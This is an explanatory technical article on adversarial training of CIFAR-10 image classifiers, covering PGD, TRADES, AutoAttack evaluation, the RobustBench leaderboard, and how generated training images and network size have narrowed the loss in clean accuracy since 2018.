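# Generated training data, model size and the clean-accuracy cost of adversarial training on CIFAR-10

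## What adversarial training is and what it costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training trains a neural network, most often an image classifier, to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small hostile changes to its input. At every training step, an attack algorithm alters the training images to make the network err, and the network then learns from the altered images. The method has outlasted most other defenses, but the finished classifier usually makes more mistakes on unaltered photographs than the same network would after normal training. On CIFAR-10, a small image collection that is the field's main test bed, this loss of accuracy shrank a good deal between 2019 and 2026. Over the same years, researchers built far larger networks and began training on far more images, lately millions produced by a generative model. It is hard to establish which of these two changes caused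 the improvement.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. According to Krizhevsky, who created it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, 50,000 of the images are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each test image therefore accounts for 0.01 percentage points of test accuracy. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel.

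In 2013 Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 the usual limit on the change is 8/255, meaning the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3 percent of the range. A person still sees the same object in the image. But the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) attributes the success of even very simple attacks to networks behaving too much like linear functions, in which many small changes add up.

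### The training objective

Standard training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

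Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\delta$ the change the attacker adds, and $\epsilon$ the limit of 8/255 on how much any single colour value can change. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that change.

No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The algorithm starts from a random point in the box and repeats

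$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection then clips any value that is more than 8 levels from the original. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2, enough to move a value most of the way across the allowed range. An ordinary training step then updates the weights, using the altered images in place of the originals.

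Two parts of this recipe are supported by observation but not by proof. First, PGD might miss a much worse change than the one it finds. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based searches won't do much better, but other kinds of search might. Second, Danskin's theorem, which justifies training on the attacked image, assumes a smoothness that common networks lack. They went ahead because the loss under attack fell steadily anyway.

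Adversarial training is also slow, because each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say it typically takes more than ten times as long as standard training. The training time grows with the size of the network and the number of images it processes, which limits the experiments researchers can run.

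### TRADES and the weight β

Zhang and colleagues started from a simple piece of bookkeeping. An image counts against a classifier's robustness for one of two reasons: the classifier gets it wrong to begin with, or it gets the image right but the image lies so close to the boundary between classes that an attacker can push it across. Their training loss, TRADES, gives each reason its own term. In the notation of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, it reads

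$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L_{\text{xent}}\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to the image. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far the attacker can move the probabilities away from what they were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The true label appears only in the first term. The penalty can therefore use images that nobody has labeled, which became useful once researchers went looking for more data.

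The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Setting it to zero removes the penalty and leaves standard training. At very large values, the best way to minimize the combined loss is to give every image the same answer, which no attacker can change but which is right for only one CIFAR-10 image in ten. Useful values lie in between. When Zhang and colleagues raised β from 0.1 to 5 on a small residual network, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. A researcher can therefore raise ordinary accuracy by lowering β, without new data or a larger network, so a gain in ordinary accuracy is evidence of progress only if resistance to attack has not fallen.

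### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under any change the attacker can make within the limit. The gap between them is the share of images that the model gets right but an attacker can flip, which is the second of TRADES's two reasons for errors under attack. For a model with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, the gap is 43.10% of the test set.

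Measuring clean accuracy takes one pass through the test set. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure, because its definition covers every possible change to an image and any real test tries only some of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that an attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak or badly tuned attack makes a model look more robust than it is. For years, papers reported robust accuracies that later attacks greatly reduced.

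AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced, is the field's answer. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune anything for a particular model:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
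- APGD on a loss built from the gaps between class scores, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, which seeks the smallest change that flips the answer.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and reads only the model's output scores, without any gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds. The variety matters because one attack can fail where another succeeds. When a network is extremely confident, for example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. One network that Croce and Hein tested kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% against the attack on score gaps. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The network of Mądry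 and colleagues dropped comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

Below, "robust accuracy" means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 unless another attack is named. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests all its entries this way, so results from different laboratories are comparable.

### Network size and generated images

Most robust models on CIFAR-10 are wide residual networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). The name WRN-28-10 means that the network has 28 layers and ten times as many channels (parallel feature maps) as the basic design, with 160, 320 and 640 in its three stages instead of 16, 32 and 64. The number of parameters grows in proportion to depth and to the square of width. A WRN-28-10 has about 36 million parameters. Gowal and colleagues give 186 million for a WRN-34-20 and 267 million for a WRN-70-16, more than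 seven times as many as a WRN-28-10.

For standard training on CIFAR-10 alone, most of that extra size does not improve accuracy. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that widening a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-28-12, with 52.5 million parameters, slightly raised the test error, from 4.17% to 4.33%. Adversarial training, however, requires the network to classify the whole box around each image correctly, and the boundary that separates boxes can be far more intricate than one that separates points. Mądry and colleagues found that networks that were too small ended up assigning every image to a single class when trained against PGD, although standard training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. This is the main reason to suspect that model size is part of why adversarial training now lowers ordinary accuracy by less than it used to.

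Adding training data is also a natural approach, since 50,000 photographs are few for such a demanding task. Researchers first added real images from other sources and later added generated ones. The generators are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new picture step by step. The usual score for their output is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. It is the distance between two bell-shaped distributions, one fitted to the features that an image-recognition network extracts from real images and the other to the features it extracts from generated ones. A lower FID is better. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, list an FID of 3.17 for DDPM (2020) and 1.97 for EDM (2022), though the two sets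 of pictures are indistinguishable by eye.

### The clean-accuracy cost

The clean-accuracy cost of a robust model is how far its clean accuracy falls below that of a normally trained reference model. The purest comparison trains the same network both ways. Mądry and colleagues did this with their wide network and got 95.2% from standard training and 87.3% from adversarial training, a cost of 7.9 points.

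Most papers don't train a matching network without adversarial training, so the measured loss of clean accuracy depends on which reference is chosen. RobustBench lists one normally trained model, a WRN-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. It also lists the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, a WRN-34-10 presented at a 2018 conference, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The difference in clean accuracy is 7.64 points, but other references are just as easy to find. The table compares four of them with the 2018 model and with the model that ranked first on the leaderboard in April 2026, a WRN-94-16 with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy.

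| Normally trained reference | Its clean accuracy | Cost, 2018 model (points) | Cost, top model of April 2026 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench: WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 7.64 | 1.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues: WRN-34-10 | 95.29% | 8.15 | 1.61 |
| Zagoruyko and Komodakis: WRN-28-10 | 96.00% | 8.86 | 2.32 |
| Best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison | 99.50% | 12.36 | 5.82 |

The robust models' clean accuracy rose by the same 6.54 points in every row, but that gain closes about 86% of the original gap to the first reference and only 53% of the gap to the last. Even the two references with the same architecture, WRN-28-10, differ by more than a point because they were trained differently. None of the four is a normally trained WRN-94-16, which would be the proper comparison for the newer model.

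Bunzel (2026) made this complaint systematically in *VanillaBench*. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, clean accuracy was on average 12.01 points lower than that of the best standard model and 7.59 points lower than that of a standard model with the same or a related architecture. (Bunzel reports these gaps as negative numbers.) The first average is useful for deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier at all, and the second comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

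Clean accuracy also varies from run to run. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times on CIFAR-10 alone, it varied by ±1.20 points around 84.85%, while robust accuracy varied by only ±0.23. A one-point difference in clean accuracy between two single runs of that kind therefore means very little. The spread narrows with more data. Wang and colleagues measured ±0.15 points of clean accuracy over five runs that used a million generated images.

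### Why data and model size are hard to separate

The two leaderboard models in the table don't show whether more images or a larger network reduced the loss of ordinary accuracy, because they differ in both. The 2018 network trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The WRN-94-16 also had 300 million generated images and is about seven times larger, by the rule that parameters grow in proportion to depth and to the square of width.

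Network size and the amount of generated data also change together within single papers. The best WRN-28-10 of Wang and colleagues used 20 million generated images and reached 92.44% clean accuracy, and their best WRN-70-16 used 50 million and reached 93.25%. The 0.81-point difference can't be attributed to network size alone, because the two runs also differed in the number of generated images, training length and batch size. Researchers trying to set a record reasonably give the largest network the most data, and the record is the result that gets onto the leaderboard.

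Other parts of the training method also changed. Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models and credited their gains to a combination of small factors, including a smoother activation function and averaging the network's weights over training. Changing β alone can shift clean accuracy by several points.

Even with better bookkeeping, it may be impossible to divide the whole gain between data and network size. Extra images may help a large network more than a small one, because the small one cannot fit them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that more data alone gained two points, a larger network alone gained one, and both together gained five. The remaining two points would come from the combination, and any split of them between data and size would be arbitrary.

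## How extra and generated images are made and mixed into training

How much a given number of extra images helps depends on where they came from, how they were labeled, whether bad ones were discarded, and how often the network processed each one. A reported total such as "one million extra images" doesn't include any of these details.

### Real photographs with machine-made labels

Because the penalty in TRADES needs no labels, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that extra images should help even without human labels. They took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79.3 million 32×32 colour images gathered by sending keywords to image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a small hand-labeled subset of the same collection, so the images match in size and style. However, most of the other images show nothing from the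 ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the keywords are a poor guide to what they show.

The method, robust self-training, ran as follows:

1. Carmon and colleagues discarded every picture that was nearly identical, pixel by pixel, to a CIFAR-10 test image, so that the network would not train on the images that later measure its accuracy. About 65.8 million candidates remained.
2. They trained a WRN-28-10 to sort pictures into eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 and a class for everything else. The examples for the eleventh class were a million random pictures whose keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10. For each of the ten real classes they kept the 50,000 candidates that this network assigned to it most confidently, 500,000 in all.
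3. Another WRN-28-10, which had standard training on CIFAR-10 alone and 96.0% clean accuracy, gave each picture a label. A label that comes from a classifier and not from a person is a pseudo-label.
4. They trained the final network with TRADES at β = 6. Every batch held 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 of the new ones.

Many of the selected images labeled "frog" or "deer" show neither animal. Carmon and colleagues left these errors in, partly because unlabeled data for other tasks would have similar faults.

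Wrong pseudo-labels did little harm. This can't be checked directly on CIFAR-10, but SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, comes with 531,000 extra images that people did label. With a smaller attack limit of 4/255, Carmon and colleagues got 75.3% accuracy on SVHN under a PGD attack without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. Nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves, though having some fixed label still mattered. When they dropped the pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10 and applied only the stability penalty to the extra images, accuracy under attack fell from 62.5% to 56.5%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently developed a similar approach and used the same collection.

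Even a collection of this size has a limited number of useful photographs. In 2020 Gowal and colleagues ranked the photographs by a standard classifier's score and took increasingly large sets from the top. They concluded that adding photographs helps only while they still relate to CIFAR-10, and that fewer do further down the ranking.

In mid-2020 the collection's makers, at MIT and New York University, took it offline, apologized, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies, as VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported. According to Science Foundation Ireland's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), the withdrawal followed research by Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), the makers said the offensive categories came from collecting images automatically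 from a list of nouns, and that people could not reliably check so many tiny pictures by hand. Robustness papers from 2021 still report models trained on the 500,000 selected pictures, but the withdrawal gave researchers a good reason to look for a substitute.

### Pictures from a generator

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) replaced the web photographs with generated ones. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) developed the idea further. Because the second paper grew out of the first and has largely the same authors, the two are not independent confirmations of each other.

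The researchers trained both the diffusion generator, DDPM, and a standard WRN-28-10 classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The DDPM was unconditional, meaning that it does not take a class as input, so the classifier, which reached 95.68% clean accuracy, assigned a pseudo-label to each generated image. The researchers sampled until they had 100,000 images per class, one million in total, and used them without ranking them by quality. For two weaker generators, BigGAN and VDVAE, they sampled 5 million images and kept the 100,000 highest-scoring in each class.

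Wang and colleagues changed the generator and the source of the labels. Their EDM was class-conditional, meaning it generates a picture of a requested class, and that class serves as the label. To make a set of 1 million, they generated 5 million pictures, 500,000 per class, scored them with a standard WRN-28-10, and kept the top 20%. For larger sets they kept every picture and lowered the share of original photographs in each batch. Their 1-million and 50-million sets therefore differ in selection and mixing as well as size, so a gain from one to the other isn't purely an effect of size.

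Scoring removes pictures that don't match their label, but it probably also favours easy, typical examples. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) used a different filter in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. They trained a network to tell generated pictures from real ones even after an attacker had altered both, and kept the generated pictures that the network rated closest to real data. This worked better than choosing pictures at random.

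### The mixing ratio and the epoch of 50,000 images

Each training batch combines original and generated images in a fixed proportion. With $r$ for the share of originals, the objective of adversarial training becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, \hat{y})\Big]$$

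where $\hat{y}$ is the pseudo-label or the requested class. In practice the TRADES loss takes the place of the attacked loss in both terms. The usual name for $r$ is the original-to-generated ratio, which is slightly misleading: a ratio of 0.3 means three original images for every seven generated ones. At $r = 1$ the generated images drop out. At $r = 0$ the network trains on generated images only, and even then, with a million DDPM pictures, Rebuffi and colleagues got higher robust accuracy than with the 50,000 photographs alone.

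Using more original images keeps the batches realistic, since the originals are real photographs with human labels, while using more generated images gives the network more new examples. The best balance depends on the generator, and images from a better one can make up a larger share of each batch. Carmon and colleagues used equal parts original images and web photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues made 30% of each batch original, and Wang and colleagues used 30% with a million generated images and 20% with more.

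An epoch normally means one pass through the training set. With 50 million generated images, one pass would be a thousand times longer than on CIFAR-10 alone, so these papers fix an epoch at 50,000 images, whatever the size of the generated set. At a ratio of 0.3, an epoch contains 15,000 original and 35,000 generated images, and at 0.2 it contains 10,000 and 40,000. A larger generated set therefore does not increase training time for the same network, batch size and number of epochs.

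Wang and colleagues' largest run lasted 2,000 epochs of 50,000 images each, or 100 million images counting repeats. The ratio of 0.2 means that 20 million of these were originals and about 80 million were generated. The generated set held 50 million different pictures, so each was used 1.6 times on average, while each of the 50,000 original photographs was used 400 times. The table gives the same calculation for other runs.

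| Run | Unique extra images | Images seen | Average uses of each extra image | Average uses of each original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, WRN-28-10 | 0.5 million | 10 million | 10 | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-28-10, 400 epochs | 1 million | 20 million | 14 | 120 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 20 million | 120 million | 4.8 | 480 |
| Wang and colleagues, WRN-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 50 million | 100 million | 1.6 | 400 |

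Confusing the size of the generated set with the number of generated images the network processes can lead to wrong conclusions about whether more data helps. A run of 400 epochs shows the network only 14 to 16 million generated images, depending on the ratio. If a researcher increases the set from 20 million images to 50 million, the number left unused rises from at least 4 million to at least 34 million, and the network still processes the same number. If results don't improve, that doesn't prove that more data is useless. Gowal and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs with a set of 100 million DDPM images. At 50,000 images per epoch, that run processed 100 million images in total, so it could have used every generated image only if it used no original photographs.

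The two numbers also depend on each other because of robust overfitting. In adversarial training on the 50,000 photographs alone, robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall late in training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Rebuffi and colleagues found that the fall disappeared when they added the 500,000 web photographs or a million DDPM images, but not when they added samples from BigGAN or VDVAE. With enough unique images of sufficient quality, it is therefore worthwhile to process many more images in total, though a longer run leaves less of the computing budget for a larger network.

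### Why pictures derived from the same 50,000 photographs can help

Generated images help adversarial training, which is surprising at first. The generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so it can't contain any information about cats or trucks that the set lacks. Many researchers doubted that generated images were varied enough to improve even standard classifiers.

But adversarial training needs more images than standard training does. When Carmon and colleagues used their 500,000 web photographs in standard training, clean accuracy rose only from 96.0% to 96.4%, because CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs already contain nearly everything an ordinary classifier of this kind can use. A robust classifier must also keep its prediction constant within a box around every image, including images outside the training set, and 50,000 boxes leave most of the space between the photographs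 unconstrained. A generator provides more images around which to apply this constraint. It can produce plausible new images because its training procedure has built-in assumptions about how pictures vary.

For generated images to help, the generator must not simply copy its training photographs. Gowal and colleagues checked this with 10,000 generated images, 10,000 training photographs and the 10,000 test photographs. They used the features of an image-recognition network to find each generated image's nearest neighbour among all the other pictures. With an ideal generator, a third of these neighbours would come from each group. For DDPM, 29.3% were training photographs, 29.2% were test photographs and 41.5% were other generated images. If DDPM had been copying, far more neighbours would have come from the training set than from the test set. This happened with Mixup, a conventional technique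 that blends two training images into one, where 90.3% of neighbours were training photographs and 3.9% were test photographs. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that this measure of similarity is only a rough guide. Using other features, Rebuffi and colleagues found that 58% of DDPM images had another DDPM image as their nearest neighbour, against 41% for the selected web photographs, so the real pictures were more varied.

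#### Coverage and the size of the network

Gowal and colleagues derived conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on unlimited real ones. The classifier that labels the generated images must be right on every realistic image. If the network being trained is limited in size, the generated images must also follow the same distribution as real ones, because the network can't fit every image and needs to use its capacity on the images most likely to occur.

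For a network of unlimited size, the requirement on the generator's distribution is much weaker. The generator needs only a nonzero chance of producing images in every region where realistic images lie, and it must not produce images that are within the attack limit of a realistic image but have a different label. Such a network can reach zero loss under attack on everything the generator produces, however unrealistic. Because the generated images cover the realistic ones, its loss under attack is zero on those too.

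This leads to the prediction that even poor images can help. Gowal and colleagues tested this with a very simple generator. For each class, they computed the average image and how the colour values vary together, then drew random images from the matching bell-shaped distribution. The results are coloured blurs with an FID of 117.62, against 3.15 for DDPM. Adding a million of them still raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 0.93 points with the best mixture, which was 80% original images. Ten runs of the same network without extra images varied by ±0.39 points, so the effect is small but probably real. When less than half of the mixture was original images, the blurs did harm, as expected for a network of limited size.

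If this account is right, a larger network should also make better use of a poor generator. A test of this used BigGAN images in place of real ones. Networks trained on a mixture of 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images, with the number of BigGAN classes in that 1% increasing from none to ten. With all ten classes present, a WRN-70-16 had 17.37 points higher robust accuracy than the much smaller ResNet-18. The difference between small and large networks shrank when most of the training images came from BigGAN. However, BigGAN images are much easier to classify robustly than photographs, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to real images.

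A perfect labeler turned out to be unnecessary. Gowal and colleagues labeled a million DDPM images using a classifier with only 74.47% clean accuracy, and still reached 58.15% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

#### Distance between generated and real images

Sehwag and colleagues treat the generator as a proxy distribution, an approximate stand-in for the source of real images. They measure the robustness of a classifier as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier trained on generated images loses robustness on real ones in two ways: it may do worse on new generated images than on those it trained on, and it may do worse on real images than on generated ones. They proved a limit on the loss from the change of source:

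$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h, \tilde{D}) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, D)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D, \tilde{D})$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $D$ the distribution of real images and $\tilde{D}$ the distribution of generated ones. The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the generated images of each class must be moved to match the real images of that class. The bound holds because if a generated image is, for example, a distance of 2 from a real image of the same class, their distances to the nearest mistake can differ by at most 2.

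Sampling more images reduces the loss on new generated images but does not bring the generator's output closer to real images. This account therefore predicts that the benefit of more images levels off at a point set by the generator's quality. Gowal and colleagues showed how large the gap between generated and real images can be. They trained one WRN-28-10 only on BigGAN samples and another only on DDPM samples, then tested both on new samples and on CIFAR-10 test images. Robust accuracy was 51.61 points lower on the real images than on the generated ones for the BigGAN network, and 5.74 points lower for the DDPM network.

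The conditional Wasserstein distance is hard to compute from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues proposed a substitute called ARC. It uses a network that tries to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker alters both. An ordinary network does this almost perfectly for every generator they tried, so its accuracy can't be used to rank them. As the attacker's limit grows, the network's accuracy drops towards 50%, sooner when the generated images are closer to the real ones. ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. They report that ARC correctly predicted which generators help most, while FID did not. FID also misranked generators in the results of Gowal and colleagues, where StyleGAN2 had a better FID than DDPM (2.57 against 3.15) but its images gave lower robust accuracy (58.17% against 60.73%).

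The mathematical support for ARC is weaker than its empirical record. Sehwag and colleagues proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC. A large ARC therefore guarantees that a generator's images are far from real data, but a small ARC does not guarantee that they are close.

Both accounts predict that a generator closer to real images should produce more robust classifiers, and Wang and colleagues found this when they replaced DDPM with EDM. The accounts differ on network size. The limit of Sehwag and colleagues applies to classifiers of every size, so it gives no reason to expect a large network to gain more from the same generated images. Gowal and colleagues do expect a larger gain, as long as the generated images cover the realistic images without matching their distribution. If they are right, part of the improvement since 2019 comes from the combination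 of data and network size.

Across mixing ratios, Gowal and colleagues found that StyleGAN2 images raised the clean accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by up to 3.45 points and DDPM images by up to 2.05, although DDPM images were better for robust accuracy. The generator that is best for robust accuracy therefore does not necessarily reduce the clean-accuracy cost the most.

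## What the RobustBench leaderboard shows

The public leaderboard RobustBench is the most convenient record of how clean and robust accuracy have changed together. On 2 April 2026 its list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 99 rows, 98 for robust models and one for a normally trained network. Each row gives the paper, the network, both accuracies and some notes on the training images. Hardly any two rows differ in just one respect, so the leaderboard rarely allows a direct comparison between the gain from changing only the images and the gain from changing only the network size. A few pairs come close, and their results are fairly consistent.

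The snapshot is also less current than its date suggests, because it has no entries from after 2024. It therefore can't show whether anyone has done better since. An early-2024 copy of the list, which Carlini gave a language model as a test question in *Initial Query*, already had 95 rows. Only four rows have been added since. Two came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and two use an add-on called MeanSparse.

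### How a model gets a row and a score

Croce and colleagues, who set up the leaderboard, accept a model only if it meets three conditions. Its gradient with respect to the image must generally be non-zero. It must always give the same answer for the same image, which rules out networks that add random noise. And it must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image. Designs that break these conditions usually make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. Entrants must also have a public paper and submit the trained network, which the maintainers test themselves.

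The leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other, headed "best known", gives the lowest robust accuracy that any evaluation has found, including attacks designed for that particular model. Models are ranked by the "best known" column, which is sensible because every attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the lowest bound is the tightest. For most models the two columns agree to within a few hundredths of a point. The robust accuracies below are the "best known" ones.

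AutoAttack also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Square Attack uses no gradients and should add little at that stage, so a larger drop means the gradients were probably misleading. This happened with a model with an unusual activation function, from the 2020 paper *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. The paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy, AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

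The extra-data column marks only models that used images from outside CIFAR-10. Images from a generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set do not count, however many there are, and appear only in a footnote. A reader who filters out the models with extra data is therefore still comparing networks trained on 50,000 different images with networks trained on 300 million.

### Why the highest AutoAttack score is not in first place

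The WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%. The same network with MeanSparse added ranks second, although its AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28% is the highest on the leaderboard.

MeanSparse modifies an already trained robust network and needs no new adversarial training. It adds an operation next to each activation function that stores the average value of every feature. The operation replaces a feature's current value with the average when the two are close and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A small adversarial change to an image mostly causes small shifts in the features, which the operation removes. Clean accuracy falls only slightly, from 93.68% to 93.60%.

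However, the operation's output is constant in a zone around the average, so its derivative there is exactly zero. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack use derivatives to choose each step, so they get no information through any feature that is currently in its flat zone, even if a slightly larger push would move the feature out of the zone and change the network's answer. The model still meets the leaderboard's condition on gradients, because many features lie outside their zones and the overall gradient is not zero.

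The stronger attack uses backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the network forward unchanged, but when computing the gradient it replaces each flat operation with a smooth substitute, such as one that simply passes its input through. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it gives the attack a direction to follow. With BPDA, the two APGD attacks reduced the MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, 0.61 points below that of the network without the add-on.

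MeanSparse showed the same reversal on two other networks. On a modified WRN-70-16 for CIFAR-10 with 71.07% robust accuracy, it raised the AutoAttack result to 72.08%, but BPDA lowered it to 68.94%. On a network from RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it raised the result from 42.67% to 44.78%, but BPDA lowered it to 42.25%. In all three cases, the network was slightly easier to fool with MeanSparse than without it when the attack accounted for the flat zones. The automatic warning was not triggered in any of these cases. As late as July 2026, Bunzel named MeanSparse as the top CIFAR-10 entry with 75.28%, which is true only of the AutoAttack column.

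### Clean and robust accuracy from 2018 to 2024

The table follows the models that marked the main steps. Only the 2018 and 2019 TRADES networks trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs alone.

| Year | Model | Network | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | WRN-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
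| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 500,000 web photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 500,000 web photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 100 million from DDPM | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million from EDM | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

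Robust accuracy rose at every step, by 29.67 points in all. Clean accuracy rose by 6.54 points overall but fell twice. It first fell with TRADES, which gained 9.04 points of robust accuracy over the 2018 network but lost 2.22 points of clean accuracy, using the same architecture and photographs. (According to a note on the leaderboard, the TRADES model used a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, so its robust accuracy is very slightly overstated.) Clean accuracy fell again, by 2.36 points, when researchers at DeepMind replaced web photographs with DDPM-generated images, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. Generated images did not produce higher clean accuracy than web photographs had until 2023.

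The 37 most robust models on the leaderboard all used extra images, real or generated. The best model trained only on the original 50,000 images is a WRN-34-20 from 2024, at rank 38, with 86.10% clean and 58.09% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is 14.05 points higher than the 2018 network's and its clean accuracy is 1.04 points lower, although it has about four times as many parameters and benefits from six years of better training methods. This is probably the simplest evidence on the leaderboard that most of the improvement in clean accuracy required extra images. It doesn't show that extra images were sufficient, because the models that used them were often larger too.

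### The same network with different images

Five entries use a WRN-70-16 and differ in what they trained on.

| Extra images for a WRN-70-16 | Model | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million from DDPM | Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million from DDPM | Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 500,000 web photographs | Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
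| 50 million from EDM | Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

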